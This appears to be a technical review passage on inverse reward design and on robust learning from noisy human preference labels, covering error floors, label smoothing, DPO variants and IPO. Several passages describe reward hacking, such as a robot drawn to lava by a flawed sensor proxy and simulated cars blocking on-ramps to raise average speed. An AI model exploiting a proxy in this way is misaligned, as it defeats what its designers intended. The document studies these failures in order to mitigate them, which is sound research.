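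Limiting Alice's function to its context makes a robot doubt only what her tests could not have revealed. This uncertainty does not come from noise, unlike the uncertainty from lowering β, which makes the robot doubt whether she chose well among behaviours she could observe. Similarly, in Jeon and colleagues' rug example, a person's choice between two paths did not show how much reaching the goal mattered.

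Assuming that the written weights contain random errors is a poor substitute for this kind of doubt. Suppose a robot ignores the training environment and treats each weight Alice wrote as the true weight plus a random error. Before reading her function, it expects each weight to be around 0, with a standard deviation of 10. If it assumes her errors have a standard deviation of 2, it takes her lava weight of 0 as strong evidence that lava is nearly harmless, and its uncertainty about that weight shrinks from 10 to about 2. To keep that uncertainty at 9, it would have to assume errors with a standard deviation of about 21. It would then be just as unsure about the weight for grass, which Alice tested carefully.

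The difference grows as feedback accumulates. A robot with a low β learns slowly, but a hundred proxies written for lava-free maps would still make it nearly certain about grass. They would leave the lava weight unchanged, because only evidence from a situation that involves lava can move it. But context doesn't protect against mistakes within the training environment. If Alice misjudges a trade-off between grass and distance that her maps test, the robot has to rely on a sensible value of β.

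The robot also needs to know the context. In an example from the interview with Filan, a company develops household robots in a warehouse full of sample rooms, so it has a record of its test environments. But someone who gives an instruction to an assistant may have only a vague picture of where the assistant will apply it, which the assistant has to guess. Hadfield-Menell also pointed out that designers often choose test environments to bring out whatever they think matters, and the model doesn't use that information.

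The choice of prior matters a lot, because the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the paper, asked how the robot should choose it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the team had used a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior out of laziness, and that a better one would allow for rare catastrophes. If the prior for lava is centred on 0, the average value of lava is also 0, as in Alice's function, so a robot that maximises average reward may still drive through it. To benefit from its uncertainty, the robot has to plan cautiously. It could, for instance, prepare for the worst of several plausible rewards, but this works only if those rewards share a reference point.

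### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps with dirt, grass, targets and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which a robot entered at least one lava square, and compared robots that used inverse reward design and cautious planning against one that optimised the proxy literally.

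In the simplest test, the robot could recognise each terrain, including lava, but had no evidence from training about how good or bad lava was. Another test modelled reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its proxy by exploiting a flaw in it. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test maps one read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The proxy used only the first sensor, so the literal robot was drawn to lava.

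The robot using inverse reward design had a reason to distrust that sensor. If the two sensors' readings for a target have weights a and b, only a + b affects behaviour as long as the sensors agree. Weights of 1 and 0 explain Alice's choice as well as weights of 0 and 1, so the robot can't infer the value of a square that looks like a target to only one sensor. It can be confident about squares that look like targets to both, and it headed for those.

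In the harder tests, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. The numbers were drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and none of them was an indicator for lava. Alice intended a reward of 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear formula to predict these rewards from the numbers, using 1,000 sampled examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigned rewards by label. Both proxies gave lava an arbitrary value.

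Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that hit lava in both of the simpler tests. It also reduced it with the raw numbers, where many weightings fit the three familiar terrains and some of them penalise lava. The results were published as a bar chart without exact figures. The bars for the two simpler tests fit on an axis that ends at 40%, while those for the unlabelled terrain needed one that ends at 80%.

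All the methods did worse with the classifier. It could only label each lava square as dirt, grass or target, and one false "target" is enough to attract a robot that takes its reward function literally. If a map had five lava squares and each independently had a one-in-three chance of that label, the chance of at least one false target would be 87%. Inverse reward design did worse partly because the classifier's labels are not a linear function of the raw numbers. The robot had to find a linear reward that reproduced the training behaviour while also working out how uncertain to be about that reward.

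The share of runs that hit lava is a narrow measure of success, since a robot that never moved would score perfectly. It also doesn't separate the benefit of the inference from that of cautious planning. The researchers had picked their planning method by comparing six versions on the two simpler tests. No human designer took part in the tests. The proxies were random in the simpler tests and were set by the researchers in the harder ones. Another NIPS reviewer asked for a real-world problem with a reward written by a human.

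Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge three further limits. The robot must repeatedly solve a planning problem during inference, which becomes too slow in complex environments. The method also assumes that a designer's errors are independent, but real designers may repeat the same mistake. Finally, it considers only linear rewards, so it can fail if no weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward. For example, if the robot saw each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there would probably be no suitable set of weights. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes linear rewards as a simplification that researchers still commonly make because it keeps the inference tractable and easy to explain.

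### Writing one reward for each environment

If a robot learns only about what the training environment contains, designers can help by using more environments. A single function that works in all of them is hard to write, however. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead has the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and multiplies the evidence:

P(w | p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(p₁ | w) · … · P(pₙ | w)

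Each factor comes from the observation model for that proxy's own environment. Alice could ignore lava on nine maps and account for it on the tenth, and only the tenth proxy would change the robot's beliefs about lava. The formula assumes that, given the true reward, each proxy depends only on its own environment, so a misconception that Alice repeats across maps would count as new evidence each time.

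Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports a study of this with 30 online participants, who used sliders to set the reward weights for a grid world with five kinds of terrain. The researchers showed them the route that a hidden true reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it on five maps, using either a separate reward function for each map or one function for all five. The researchers then measured the robot's regret on 100 new maps.

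Writing separate functions led to lower regret (p < 0.01) and took less time (p = 0.04) than writing a single function. Participants rated separate functions 5.49 for ease of use on average, compared with 2.35 for a single function. Applying inverse reward design to the single function improved its results, but separate functions still did significantly better. Everyone wrote the separate functions first, which may have put that method at a slight disadvantage because participants had less practice. Another study, which balanced the order and had 60 people use a simulated robot arm, produced similar results.

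These studies come closer to real reward design than Lavaland does. But the participants were copying a route they could see, so unlike Alice, they could not forget something they wanted.

In another study, 80 participants finished a map faster when a larger share of the possible reward functions produced the right route on it (p < 0.0001). But when many functions produce the right route, many true rewards fit the designer's choice. This implies that the maps that are easiest to write a reward for tend to give the robot the least information about the true reward.

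### Asking about behaviour that isn't the best

The final proxy may barely reflect a feature even if that feature was present in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that books flights for Alice. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function includes only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the assistant switches to a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks she has finished. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. The next time it books a flight, it picks a cheap overnight one.

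The assistant can't tell how much Alice dislikes flying overnight just from knowing that the nonstop flight was best. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have it ask her to choose from a small set of reward functions. It might offer two that ignore layovers, one leading to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. Neither flight is the one she wants most, but if she chooses the $8 flight, that shows she dislikes flying overnight. After each answer, the assistant updates its posterior with the formula from inverse reward design, and Z(w) now needs only one term for each function offered.

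Several small questions can eventually reveal much more than one large one. If Alice never errs and there are ten possible reward functions, asking her to choose the best has ten possible outcomes, while asking her to compare them in pairs can reveal which of 3,628,800 possible rankings is hers. In simulations, choosing from the full set was more useful for the first question, but after as few as five questions, choosing from small random sets produced better behaviour in new environments. Asking the questions with the highest expected information gain worked better still.

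One of their simulations shows how a robot can become overconfident even when β is right. The true reward included interactions between pairs of features, so it was not linear. When the robot could consider such rewards, it learned well even though it showed the simulated person only linear functions. When it wrongly assumed the true reward was linear, its posterior narrowed but it still behaved poorly in new environments.

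The simulated people answered according to the observation model, with the same β of 0.5 that the robot assumed, so these results don't show how well the method works with real designers. Mindermann and colleagues note that β may need tuning for each application, since too low a value wastes answers and too high a value can lead to overfitting. Better questions can't reveal the value of lava if no training map contains any. A batch version addresses this by asking about several maps at a time and introducing new features in later batches.

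### Later work on written goals

Planning has remained an obstacle. At least one attempt at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to scale up inverse reward design was hard to get working. More recent research often still treats a written reward as only a proxy, but without computing a full posterior over true rewards.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human comparisons to correct a hand-written reward function. For example, a designer who wants traffic to flow might reward a high average speed, and the cars might learn to block highway on-ramps. The method trains a policy on the written function, and people compare that policy's behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy. The method then changes the function only where it has given bad behaviour too much reward. A few such repairs may be enough. The method needs new feedback to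 discover a problem, whereas with inverse reward design the robot in Lavaland can doubt the value of lava before anyone has commented on it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats hand-written rewards and rewards learned from human feedback as imperfect proxies. It aims to weaken the learning signal where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward.

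*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) leaves context out of its model altogether, assuming that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts. In inverse reward design, by contrast, the proxy depends on the environment the designer tested it in. Without that dependence, the robot could not tell that Alice had tested her grass penalty but not her treatment of lava.

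For language models, the written goal is often a prompt. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the user's prompt as the proxy reward and the user's intent as the true reward. The gap between them includes unstated requirements, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user rejected without recording why. An agent can do everything the prompt says and still violate the user's intent, as Alice's robot did.

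Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has included the related principle that models should understand what people intend and value instead of simply following instructions literally, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This principle is meant to guide a model's judgement and, unlike inverse reward design, includes no observation model or posterior.

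## Allowing for wrong answers in comparisons

People who compare outputs for an AI may spend only seconds on each answer, and they sometimes make mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so this means a 5% chance of a wrong answer even when one output is clearly better.

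In their main experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips from a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to say which was better. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while the AI learned to earn that reward. The method could teach behaviour that is hard to specify by hand. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

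### Why Bradley–Terry leaves no room for slips

Christiano and colleagues thought that people have a constant chance of error, whereas under Bradley–Terry that chance shrinks towards 0 in clear cases. For example, someone may hit the wrong key just as often when one clip is obviously better as when the two are close.

A lower β can't capture this without distorting the close calls. Suppose people choose the worse clip 5% of the time when the gap is 10. Bradley–Terry can match that only if β is about 0.29, but it then predicts that they choose the worse clip 43% of the time when the gap is 1, which is close to a coin toss. An error floor, a fixed chance that the answer is wrong, avoids this problem:

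P(A preferred to B | r) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Here ε is the flip rate, the chance that the recorded answer reverses the one Bradley–Terry would have produced. Christiano and colleagues' assumption corresponds to ε = 0.05. With β = 1, this model predicts 5% wrong answers at a gap of 10 and 29% at a gap of 1.

The floor also limits how much an AI can learn from one answer, which can multiply the odds between two hypotheses by at most (1 − ε)/ε. In the example with two hypotheses, where A is worth either 2 more than B or 2 less, a choice of A now multiplies the odds on hypothesis 1 by 5.4 instead of 7.4. If A is worth either 10 more or 10 less, the factor drops from about 22,000 to 19. But the model treats slips as independent, so three choices of A in a row would still multiply those odds by about 6,800.

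Christiano and colleagues reported that the 10% assumption and several other changes had helped in early experiments. When they later removed parts of their method one at a time, they did not test removing this assumption. Those tests used simulated answers that were always right, so they could not have shown a benefit from it. On most of the Atari games, real people's answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. They suggest that human error, disagreement between contractors, and the contractors' uneven pace of work may explain the difference.

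### Reward models and DPO

Developers of language models usually fit a single reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model against it. They rarely compute a full posterior over rewards.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines these two steps by using the language model as its own reward model. The reward for an answer is τ · ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model now gives the answer and π₀ is the probability that it did so before this training. The constant τ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Papers on DPO call this constant β, but it is not the rationality coefficient. In *Lecture 6* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes DPO as a breakthrough in accessibility, because many groups were then struggling to reproduce the two-step method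 with open-source tools.

Both methods learn from comparisons by minimising a loss, a number that is lower when the model fits the data better. Δ is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the other one. With β set to 1, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), and the plain loss is −ln p. If the model gives the other answer a much higher reward, the plain loss is roughly |Δ|, so one wrong label can outweigh many correct ones.

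### Three ways to use a flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, set out three losses for data with a flip rate of ε. The error floor puts the chance of a flip inside the logarithm:

floor loss = −ln[(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)]

Label smoothing trains the model on a softened label. At ε = 0.05, it treats a choice of A as 95% for A and 5% for B, even though the person gave a definite answer. Eric Mitchell proposed this for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO:

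smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) · ln p − ε · ln(1 − p)

Robust DPO, or rDPO, is Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' own method. It subtracts the reversed label instead of adding it, then rescales the result:

corrected loss = [−(1 − ε) · ln p + ε · ln(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

The floor and smoothing are related by Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

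ln[(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)] ≥ (1 − ε) · ln p + ε · ln(1 − p)

Reversing the signs shows that the smoothed loss is never less than the floor loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use this to present smoothing as an approximation to the floor, but the approximation is poor when a label strongly contradicts the model. These are the losses at ε = 0.05:

| Gap in favour of the recorded answer | Plain | Error floor | Smoothing | Corrected |
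|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 9.50 | 10.56 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 4.76 | 5.28 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.26 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.56 |

The floor limits the influence of bad labels. The loss never exceeds ln 20, or about 3.00, however strongly a label contradicts the model. The slope of the loss measures how strongly the label influences the model. Under the plain loss, the slope approaches its maximum of 1 as the gap between model and label grows. Under the floor, it peaks at 0.63 at a gap of about 1.5, then falls to 0.11 at a gap of 5 and below 0.001 at a gap of 10. The small slope at large gaps helps if the label is wrong, but it also means that a confidently wrong model barely learns from a correct label.

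Smoothing limits confidence instead. The smoothed loss equals the plain loss plus εΔ, a penalty proportional to the gap Δ. If every label favours A, the gap settles at ln 19, or about 2.94, where the model gives A a probability of 95%. But the penalty for contradicting a label still has no upper limit, so a bad label affects the model almost as much as before.

The corrected loss equals the plain loss minus εΔ/(1 − 2ε), where Δ is the reward gap in favour of the recorded label, so it gives the model an extra incentive to widen that gap. On average, random flips add ε times the gap in favour of the correct label to the plain loss, and the correction subtracts the same amount. If ε matches the true flip rate, the average corrected loss on flipped data therefore equals the plain loss on clean data. But if every label for a pair favours A, the corrected loss keeps falling without limit as the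 gap grows. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' theoretical guarantees assume that the rewards are bounded.

The correction also gives every label more weight in training updates, including the flipped ones. At ε = 0.4 it adds 2 to a weight that would otherwise be at most 1. Training still moves the model in the right direction on average because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, but the result is noisier. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that the method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.2 times as much at a flip rate of 5%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

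### Smoothing does not undo the noise

Smoothing and the correction change the learned gap in opposite directions. Suppose people prefer A to B 98% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 3.89, but 20% of the recorded answers are randomly reversed. With many answers about this pair, only about 78.8% will favour A. The plain loss fits this rate and learns a gap of 1.31. With ε set to 0.2, both the floor and the correction recover the gap of 3.89, while smoothing moves the 78.8% closer to one half and learns a gap of 0.72.

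All four losses still rank A above B. With unlimited data on every pair, random flips at any rate below one half would change the size of the gaps but not their direction. But a language model usually trains on many pairs with a single label each, so it has to infer from similar cases which labels are probably wrong, rather than memorise every label, including the wrong ones.

### Experiments with random flips

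Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews. They had GPT-2 Large, a small language model, write continuations of real reviews. The true reward came from a sentiment classifier and was close to 1 for a very positive review. They kept only pairs with a clear difference, randomly reversed 40% of the labels, and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 training steps, plain DPO scored 0.88, smoothing 0.83, and the corrected loss 0.99, which matched plain DPO trained on clean labels.

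When the researchers trained a separate reward model, the score was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction. Smoothing therefore helped here, although it had hurt in the other set-up. Both tests suited the correction, because the researchers had created exactly the kind of noise it assumes.

They also used a dataset of real human judgements about whether chatbot answers were helpful and harmless, without adding noise. They did not know its flip rate, so they tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 with the corrected loss and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, a larger language model, DPO raised the win rate by 45.8%, smoothing by 39.2% and the corrected loss by 51.2%. However, they had chosen ε by how well the corrected loss did on part of the test set and used the same value for smoothing, which gave the corrected loss an advantage.

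Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, found smaller benefits from the correction. They trained two language models on three datasets, flipping none, 20% or 40% of the comparisons, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Flipping 20% lowered DPO's win rate by 1.5 to 14.4 percentage points, although they cite an estimate that a 10% increase in noise may cut it by 30%. With 40% flipped, the corrected loss did better than plain DPO for all six combinations of model and dataset, though by less than one point for two of them. With no added flips, it did worse for all six.

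ROPO adds the term 1 − p to the plain loss, where 1 − p is the probability that the model gives to the answer the person rejected. This term lies between 0 and 1, so, as with the floor, a label that strongly contradicts the model has little influence on training. ROPO also drops the 20% of examples with the highest loss and adds new pairs in which it treats the model's own answers as worse than the original ones.

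The 1 − p term is unusual in that it can be used without knowing the flip rate. Reversing a share ε of the labels multiplies the term by 1 − 2ε and adds a constant, so the best solution stays the same at any rate below one half. The drawback is that this solution always predicts the majority's choice with certainty. A model trained on that term alone would learn which answer most people prefer, but not whether the majority is 55% or 95%. Liang and colleagues keep some of the plain loss partly because softer predictions might help to avoid discrimination against minorities.

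ROPO did best in every test, but some of its advantage probably has little to do with noise. With Mistral-7B, it won 79% of comparisons on a summarisation task with no added flips, while DPO won 63%. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the original labels were noisy, but the newly generated pairs could also explain it. When they added the changes one at a time on a chatbot dataset with 40% flips, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it to 88.1%, and the extra pairs lowered it to 87.7%.

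### Reweighting and small clean sets

A developer who has a few labels known to be right can use them to find out which of the others to trust. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, compared this approach with one that needs no clean labels. In both versions, a small network weights each training pair based on the sum and difference of the rewards that the language model implicitly gives the two answers. The version with clean labels adjusts these weights so that training on the weighted data makes the language model do well on the clean set.

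The other version checks for consistency. It translates a prompt into Chinese and back into English. The new wording shouldn't change which answer is better, so the method adjusts the weights until the model's prediction for the new wording matches its confident prediction for the old one. This can expose a label that the model has merely memorised, but not a mistake that it makes under both wordings.

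Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and on chatbot dialogues with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels randomly flipped. GPT-5.1 then compared the trained models' responses with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts. On a scale where 1 means equal to DPO and 2 means winning every time, the clean-label version scored between 1.23 and 1.59, and the consistency version between 1.24 and 1.61. The consistency version did better in five of the six settings, so the clean set had no clear advantage. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small set may not represent the full range of preferences even if all its labels are right.

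A much simpler rule multiplies each pair's loss by p, the probability that the model already gives to the recorded answer. Like the error floor, this gives little weight to labels with a very low p. The rule slightly outperformed the learned weights in two settings and did worse in the other four.

The weights the network learned separated correct labels from flipped ones less well as the noise increased. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, correct labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

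### Noise that depends on the example

People are more likely to make mistakes on some comparisons than on others, for instance when both answers are long and technical. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore use an error floor with a separate ε for each pair. They estimate ε from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the rewards the model implicitly gives the answers. They alternate between training the language model and training the noise model.

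If the estimated ε for a pair reaches 0.5, the label has no effect. Above 0.5, the label counts as evidence for the other answer, because the estimate implies that the person probably meant to choose that one. A single ε below 0.5, shared by all pairs, cannot reverse a label in this way.

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers, after flipping some labels according to a rule based on features of the answers. They then measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly. With 40% of the labels flipped, plain DPO ranked 51.9% of the pairs correctly, smoothing 53.9%, and the corrected loss 47.7%, which is worse than guessing. Their own method ranked 70.8% correctly.

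This test suited the method well. The rule flipped the label of every pair whose score passed a threshold, and one of the features it used, answer length, was also available to the method. Once the method had learned the rule, it could reverse the flipped labels, which may be why its accuracy was higher with 40% flips than with 10% (67.2%). Without added flips, it ranked 73.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for DPO, but the two methods' answers had nearly the same win rates (66.9% and 67.0%).

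In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) doubt labels that disagree with those of similar examples. They match each recorded label to the reward model's predictions for texts with a similar meaning and leave out the labels that fit worst. This worked best when the share left out was roughly the share of labels that had been flipped, so the developer still needs some idea of how noisy the data is. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the errors follow a consistent pattern.

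They tested it on ratings of single answers, after converting the ratings into two categories and flipping some of them. They also tested an error floor that is the same for every example, with flip rates estimated from the data. On the three datasets, the floor reduced the average squared error by 2.5% to 7%, and their own method reduced it by 11% to 36%. The practical gains were smaller. When they used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, its score on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, was 0.727 with the ordinary reward model and 0.745 with theirs.

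The next table compares results at 40% flips from the experiments with DPO. Each row has its own scale, and higher is better.

| Experiment | Plain DPO | Smoothing | Corrected loss | ROPO or newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, film reviews, sentiment score | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | – |
| Liang and colleagues, chatbot answers with Mistral-7B, % won | 82.7 | 58.9 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
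| Liang and colleagues, summaries with Llama-2-7B, % won | 35.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 79.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback, % ranked correctly | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| Qu and colleagues, summaries, score against DPO | 1 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.50 |

The corrected loss did better than plain DPO whenever the flips were random, but worse when they depended on the example. The results for smoothing are inconsistent, possibly because smoothing shrinks the reward gaps, so a model with the same τ changes less during training. A lower τ might partly offset this. None of these DPO experiments tested an error floor with a single ε, although Christiano and colleagues had used one in 2017.

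### How many labels are wrong

Pan and colleagues also estimated the noise in five public datasets. They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels contradicting a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Labels from | Examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
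| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The two highest figures are probably not flip rates. A classifier that can't predict people's preferences will disagree with about half of the labels even if they are all correct. HH-RLHF's training set has about 161,000 comparisons, so the 321,600 examples are probably single answers, each labelled as chosen or rejected. This may have made prediction harder, because a rejected answer can still be good, and a classifier that is given one answer at a time can't compare it with the better one. On HH-RLHF, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also got their best results with ε = 0.1, the lowest value they tried.

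Low figures don't prove that the labels are right, either. If a language model makes the same mistake throughout a dataset, the classifier can learn the mistake and predict the same wrong labels.

Liang and colleagues cite several studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%. These figures are hard to use as ε unless the developer knows what they measure. For example, the rate at which two answers disagree is higher than the flip rate. If each answer is wrong 15% of the time, independently, two answers to the same question disagree 25.5% of the time. Some disagreement also comes from close calls, which the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for, so a developer who includes it in ε corrects for it twice.

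Clear cases are better for estimating ε, because the Bradley–Terry part of the model predicts almost no errors on them. In the three-day retest of chatbot answers, people had first called one answer much better in some pairs. The agreement on those pairs implies that people departed from their usual choice about 15% of the time, but some of the first judgements may have been mistakes. A developer can get a cleaner estimate by mixing in questions with an obvious answer and measuring how often people get them wrong.

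### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Liang and colleagues proved that the corrected loss has the same best solution with and without flips only if ε equals the real flip rate. Smoothing has this property only at ε = 0.5, where every pair's label becomes an even split and the model learns nothing from it. The table uses the earlier pair, where people prefer A 98% of the time, 20% of the answers are reversals, and the true gap is 3.89.

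| Assumed ε | Gap learned with the floor or the correction | Gap learned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 0.10 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 3.89 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | no limit | 0.59 |

Underestimating ε does little harm here, since the floor and the correction still get closer to the true gap than the plain loss does. Overestimating it is riskier. B receives 21.2% of the recorded answers, and if the developer assumes a higher flip rate than that, the assumed errors account for all of B's support and the gap grows without limit. This growth keeps slowing under the floor because the gradient fades as the gap widens, but the gradient doesn't fade under the corrected loss.

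Setting ε higher than the measured noise makes smoothing more cautious but makes the corrected loss more extreme. With the floor, it has both effects, because each answer is weaker evidence of which option is better, yet a long run of consistent answers suggests a very large gap between the options, much as it does with a low β. A designer who sets ε this high therefore needs smoothing or some other limit on the size of the rewards.

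A flip rate that is right on average can still be wrong for most pairs. If people never err on easy comparisons and err 40% of the time on hard ones, an ε of 0.2 is too high for the easy comparisons and too low for the hard ones.

An error floor can also delay a needed correction. Suppose an AI puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favor of a wrong reward over the true one, and people object to a choice where the true reward favors one option by 10 and the wrong reward favors the other by 10. Without a floor, one objection would be enough to make the AI favor the true reward. With a floor, it takes three objections at ε = 0.05 and five at ε = 0.2. People probably press an emergency stop by accident less often than they click the wrong answer, so a designer could give stop commands a lower ε.

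## Collecting graded answers instead of verdicts

Error floors and label smoothing start from a definite verdict and add doubt afterwards, often the same amount for every pair. People can instead express doubt themselves by calling two answers equally good, calling one "slightly better", or saying that they are 70% sure. Developers can also show the same pair to several people and record how many chose each answer.

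### From graded answers to soft labels

A developer can turn each of these into a soft label, a probability q for A that replaces the certain verdict. If p is the probability that the model gives to A, the loss is:

loss = −q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

Label smoothing has the same form, but here q varies from pair to pair. The loss is lowest when p equals q, so under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the reward gap settles at ln(q / (1 − q)). If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict, q becomes 1 and the gap grows without limit, just as it would if everyone had chosen A.

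| Feedback | Soft label for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| A tie | 50% | 0 |
| Six of ten people choose A | 60% | 0.41 |
| One person is 70% sure of A | 70% | 0.85 |
| "A is slightly better" | 75% | 1.10 |
| "A is significantly better" | 95% | 2.94 |

The last two labels come from an earlier scheme that Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They point out that such numbers are arbitrary because they are not based on a model of how people use the scale. Developers can also compute a label from separate ratings of the two answers. In one method that Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) discuss in *C-3DPO*, the label is a logistic function of the difference in ratings, so ratings of 4 and 3 give a label of 73%.

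Using the share of votes as a soft label adds nothing if the developer already trains on every vote. Six votes for A and four for B produce the same total loss as ten copies of a 60% label for A. The soft label helps only if the developer would otherwise reduce the ten votes to one majority verdict. It can also be too extreme when few people vote. If all three voters choose A, the label is 100%, and adding one imaginary vote to each side would lower it to 80%.

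A reward gap from a share of votes measures how lopsided the vote was. One from stated confidence measures how likely the person thinks they are to be right, and one from a scale measures how much better they think A is. If everyone finds A slightly better, the vote is unanimous and its gap has no limit, but the scale in the table gives a gap of only 1.10.

### Why DPO takes certain verdicts to extremes

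DPO computes rewards from the model's own probabilities, so the reward gap can become infinite only if the probability of the rejected answer falls to zero. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that this probability falls to zero whatever the value of τ, the constant meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

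The preference may not actually be unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three people will all choose A about half of the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. The two-step method may be less affected, because developers usually constrain the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to constrain, so it lacks that protection.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the gap a finite target:

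IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

Here h is the reward gap in favour of the chosen answer, divided by τ, so each verdict pulls the reward gap towards 1/2. If a share q of the verdicts favour A, the gap in favour of A averages out to (2q − 1)/2.

| Share of verdicts for A | Reward gap with DPO | Reward gap with IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

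Suppose the model originally gave A and B equal probability and everyone prefers A. DPO raises A's share of their combined probability to 100% at any τ. IPO raises it to 99.3% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10, so a larger τ keeps the model closer to its original probabilities, as intended.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. In one problem with three answers, they compared each pair once. DPO put all the probability on the winner at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the original probabilities when τ was high.

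A reward gap of 1/2 corresponds to a soft label of 62%, and Asadi and colleagues argue that IPO avoids the extremes simply because it uses soft labels. Any other soft label short of certainty would also give DPO a finite target. But IPO's target is the same for every verdict, however obvious the choice, and it may be too small to correct a bad starting point. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. At τ = 1, this happens if the rejected answer was originally more than 1.65 times as likely as the chosen one. At τ = 0.1, the ratio would have to exceed 148.

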